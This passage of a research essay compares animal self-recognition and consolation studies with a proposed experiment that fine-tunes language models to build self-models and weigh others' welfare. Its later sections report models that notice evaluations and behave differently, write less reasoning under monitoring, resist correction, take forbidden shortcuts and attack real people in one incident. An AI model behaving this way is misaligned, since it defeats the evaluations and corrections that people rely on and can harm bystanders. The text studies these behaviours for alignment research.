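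For the chimpanzee test, researchers would give every animal in several groups the mark test, then watch the same animals after natural fights. They would also record each animal's age, rank, friendships and number of chances to console. With 50 chimpanzees, the number Brooker and colleagues observed, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.39 between passing and consoling. It would need about 85 chimpanzees to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

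Unreliable measurements would increase the number of animals needed. A measure has a reliability of 1 if repeating it always ranks the animals the same way. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but the mark test has a reliability of 0.5 and the consolation measure 0.6. The researchers would then observe a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27, and would need about 100 animals.

Testing the tool view also requires a measure of competition. The same chimpanzees could compete with a human for food, as in Hare's experiments, and solve a puzzle alone. If those that pass the mark test console others more and compete better than those that fail, but do no better on the puzzle, general cleverness is an unlikely explanation.

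Prairie voles need a self-recognition test based on smell, just as cleaner wrasse needed marks that looked like parasites. Researchers could add a faint odour to a vole's own scent and to its cagemate's. They should first check that voles notice the odour by itself. A vole that reacts to any change in a familiar smell should investigate both scents equally, whereas one that recognises its own scent may respond differently when that scent is changed. If 20% of voles that recognise their own scent showed this in the test, a group of 20 such voles would all fail only about 1% of the time.

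A vole that knows its own scent may still not know when it is afraid, and knowing that matters more for Gallup's argument. Researchers could train voles to choose one door after a drug that causes mild anxiety and another after salt water, then see which door a vole chooses after watching its partner receive a shock. Choosing the "anxious" door would suggest that the vole had caught its partner's distress. If the vole could also learn to choose a third door when its partner is anxious and it is not, it would be distinguishing its partner's state from its own. De Waal's account predicts that voles able to do this would console more than voles that only catch the distress.

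Researchers could test whether teaching monkeys to recognize themselves makes them console others more. They would teach half of each group to find marks on themselves with a mirror, using the laser and food rewards from earlier training experiments. The other half would get the same laser spots, food and practice, but would see a delayed video of themselves, which would not move when they did. Tonkean macaques are a good choice because monkeys in stricter hierarchies may avoid victims for fear of attack. If monkeys without mirror training consoled victims after 10% of fights and those with it did so after 20%, about 200 fights per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need more fights if the same few monkeys kept fighting.

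If training had no effect on consoling, this would count against the precondition view only if the monkeys had learned more than a trained response. We would know they had only if they also used the mirror, without prompting, to look at parts of their bodies that the training never involved. A separate contest over hidden food would show whether training had made them better rivals.

A phylogenetic model can compare species by placing each lineage in one of four states: neither ability, self-recognition only, consolation only, or both. If self-recognition is a precondition, lineages without it should never gain consolation. If the two abilities are unrelated and half of the tree has self-recognition, six independent origins of consolation would all fall in that half only 1 time in 64.

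The model should account for tests that fail to detect an ability, and should include brain size, care of young and strictness of hierarchy. Researchers should choose species before knowing the results, including some that seem unlikely to have either ability.

### A two-by-two experiment with language models

Researchers could start with identical copies of a language model and train half of them to give weight to others' welfare. Within each half, they would train some copies to predict their own behaviour and give the rest placebo training of the same length and difficulty. This produces four groups:

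| Training | Precondition view | Irrelevance view | Tool view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Little help | Little help | Little help and some exploitation |
| Self-model only | More help | Little help | More exploitation |
| Weight only | Little help | More help | Help when the need is obvious |
| Both | More help | As much help as with the weight only | More help, even when the need is hard to see |

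The precondition view predicts that only the self-model will affect how much the agent helps, and the irrelevance view predicts that only the weight it gives to others' welfare will. The tool view predicts an interaction, in which the self-model should increase help when that weight is high and exploitation when it is low.

The table gives the strongest form of the precondition view, in which a self-model is enough for concern. If a self-model is only necessary for concern, help should appear only in copies with both kinds of training, which is close to what the tool view predicts. The copies with only the weight would then be the most informative, because they should help when a need is obvious if the tool view is right, but show no concern if a self-model is necessary for it.

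#### Setting the weight

Researchers could make *w* in the two-by-two experiment one of the hidden numbers in a method used by Plunkett and others, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes. Plunkett and others drew five numbers between −100 and 100, each setting how much one feature of an option mattered, and fine-tuned a model on 5,000 choices that followed from them. The examples never stated the numbers, but the researchers knew them and could check the model's account of its own priorities against them.

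Written instructions are simpler. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, told three models what to value and inferred their actual priorities from three games. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, their formula values an outcome at

(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*

where *X* is the model's payoff, *Y* is its partner's and *a* is the share of concern that goes to the partner. Instructions meant to set *a* to 0 and 1 produced averages of 0.052 and 0.929.

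Since *w* = *a*/(1 − *a*), these averages give *w* values of about 0.05 and 13. A *w* of 0.5 would require an *a* of one third. Instructions can produce very different weights, but they also tell the model which role to play. Hidden training is therefore the better method for this experiment.

Copies trained to make generous choices will help in similar situations, so that help is weak evidence of concern. The test should therefore involve kinds of need that the training did not include. If copies without a self-model helped with these too, the precondition view would be harder to defend.

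#### Choosing a placebo

Extra training can change a model regardless of what the training contains. Ishikawa and colleagues gave each pair of oppositely trained models the same random starting values, which is worth copying, but a model trained in the opposite direction is not a neutral comparison.

A better placebo task is predicting another model's behaviour in the same situations. This could also teach a copy about others in general, so another group should predict something non-social, such as the output of a computer program. If self-prediction and predicting another model had the same effect, self-knowledge would not be the cause.

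The groups should have equal scores on general tests such as mathematics and reading, but they should not be matched on their ability to predict others. According to the tool view, a self-model affects behaviour through this ability, so matching the groups on it could remove the effect under study.

Each group also needs several separate training runs, because chance differences in a single run can affect all of the resulting model's answers, even if researchers collect thousands. If help rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, researchers would need about nine runs per group, or 36 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 20 points.

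### Checking that the self-model is real

A model can describe its behaviour accurately just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured this across nine evaluations and 12 model set-ups. They asked each model how often it would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared its predictions with its measured behaviour:

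| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" and shown the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, with the items | 0.35 |

The models seemed to have a theory of AI assistants but little knowledge specific to themselves. If a copy has a trained self-model, its answers about itself should therefore predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI in general or other models' answers do.

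This check works only for behaviour that differs between models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to it as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. In their data, it ranged from about 0.04 for which subjects a model found hard to about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow policies. Researchers should train self-prediction on behaviour with a high share.

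Training can also make a self-model out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' behaviour changed, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. The two-by-two experiment must therefore measure *w* again after training. If self-prediction raised *w* but neither placebo did, that would be evidence against the tool view's assumption that a self-model leaves an agent's aims unchanged.

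Copies in the placebo groups may acquire a self-model anyway, as Betley's models did when they learned to write insecure code. Researchers should test self-knowledge in all four groups and, if the placebo copies show it, treat the experiment as a comparison between weaker and stronger self-models.

#### Does the model look inward?

Some evidence suggests that models have inside information about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. But critics cited by *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that a simple statistical method applied to the input text can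 do as well as a model on some tests of introspection.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recommends looking for an internal process that produces both the behaviour and the report. Normandale and colleagues propose checking self-reports by having a model describe its own attention, which could help because researchers can measure attention in a network directly.

The tool view doesn't require introspection, since an agent could use a written record of its past behaviour as a self-model, but Gallup's argument does, because the agent has to know its own states. Training an agent to predict its own behaviour would therefore be a fairer test of the tool view than of Gallup's argument. In either case, researchers should also disrupt the self-model after training. If this doesn't change how much the agent helps or exploits others, the agent probably wasn't using the self-model.

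### Measuring help, exploitation and acceptance of correction

The experiments should use games in which helping a partner lowers the model's own overall earnings. Abels and colleagues found that partners could do well in two of their games even when a model gave them almost no weight, because protecting a shared resource also protected the model's earnings.

Varying how much an agent must give up to help can separate concern from skill at noticing need. In the earlier worked example, an agent helps when it would give up less than 10*wp*, where *p* is its estimate of the probability that the other is in need. If researchers tell the model that the other is in need, *p* is 1, and the model will give up as much as 10*w*. If it has to infer the need, it will give up as much as 10*wp*. Suppose the limit is 5 when the model is told of the need and 3 when it must infer it. Its *w* is then 0.5 and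 its *p* is 0.6. On the tool view, a self-model should improve *p* without changing *w*.

De Waal might expect *w* to rise as well, but only in an agent that shares another's distress. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving language models internal states to regulate. It cites the finding that simulated agents helped only when their states were coupled. Repeating the two-by-two experiment with coupling in place of the trained weight would test de Waal's account more fairly.

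Researchers could measure exploitation by letting a model take computing time that belongs to its partner, with and without a log that the partner can read. A better self-model should make a selfish copy take more only when there is no log. If the copy took more in both conditions, it might have become careless rather than strategic.

Researchers could test acceptance of correction by having a person tell the model to stop or change its plan halfway through a task, then recording whether it complies or looks for a way around the instruction. The tool view predicts more resistance from selfish copies with a self-model when resisting would benefit them. But a caring copy might also resist a correction that harmed someone else, so the test should include some corrections that protect the beneficiary, some that harm it and some that affect only the model. Complying with all three kinds would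 suggest obedience rather than concern for the beneficiary.

### Varying who benefits

Experiments should let the model give each kind of help to a copy of itself, a different model and a person, keeping the recipient's need, the benefit of the help and what the model gives up the same. A model that cares about others in general should help all three to a similar degree, whereas one that favours its copies should help the copy more.

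The recipient should have no choice to make in return, so that a selfish model can't benefit from a copy making the same choice. Researchers should also swap the labels, so that the model is sometimes told it is helping a copy when it is helping a different model. If the label affects the model's giving more than the recipient's actual behaviour does, the model is favouring what it takes to be itself.

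A fourth recipient could be an ordinary tool, to check whether the model is simply avoiding damage of any kind.

### Imitation, wording and stated preferences

Human writing contains many stories about machines that become self-aware and then turn kind or dangerous. A model trained to predict itself could start to act out such a story. To test for this, researchers could give another group of copies a false self-model by training them on a different model's behaviour labelled as their own. If false and accurate self-models had the same effect, the copies would be responding to the idea of having a self rather than to accurate self-knowledge.

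Wording changed the results of Long and Teplica's public goods game, so each test needs many versions. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, varying the length, payoffs and partner's strategy. Even so, models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another, so a result from a single game could be misleading.

Economic games also leave out much of social life. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a wider range of situations and found that agents became less prosocial under unequal policies. The two-by-two experiment should include everyday tasks as well as games, and treat all four groups with equal fairness.

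A model's self-reported concern for others is a poor substitute for any of these tests. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time but rated their own altruism at 77.5% of the maximum. The two percentages are on different scales, so the gap is not an exact measure of exaggeration. Blandfort and Pawar found a clearer bias, with models predicting less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

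One-off choices can also mislead. When Abels and colleagues gave models no instructions about what to value, such choices suggested that the models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally. But in all three games, the same models gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff.

### Models that suspect a test

According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated.

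*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that noticing a test does not always change behaviour. Anthropic's audit linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But according to cheema, the company published little about the size of the effect or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

Telling a model that its behaviour is being measured can have a large effect on what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

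This is a particular problem for the two-by-two experiment, because a model that knows more about itself may also know that people often test it. Suppose every copy exploits its partner in 34% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 7% when it suspects a test. If copies with a self-model were suspicious in 80% of runs and the others in 20%, those with a self-model would exploit their partners 12.4% of the time and the others 28.6%. The self-model would seem to have made the copies kinder, even though both groups cared equally about their partners.

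Researchers could add the warning line to a random half of the runs in every group. If the self-model reduced exploitation only in runs without the line, suspicion would be a likely explanation. They can't rely on the model's written reasoning to detect suspicion, because 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

More realistic tests would help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates the settings in which people actually use models. But a model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in a security test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were not real. But it also frequently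 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the attacks.

Small agents trained from scratch offer a further check because their training includes no text about AI tests or self-aware machines. If a self-model made language models more helpful but had no such effect on these agents, the difference could be due to imitation, suspicion or the language models' greater ability. If the same interaction between self-model and weight appeared in both, imitation or suspicion could not easily explain it.
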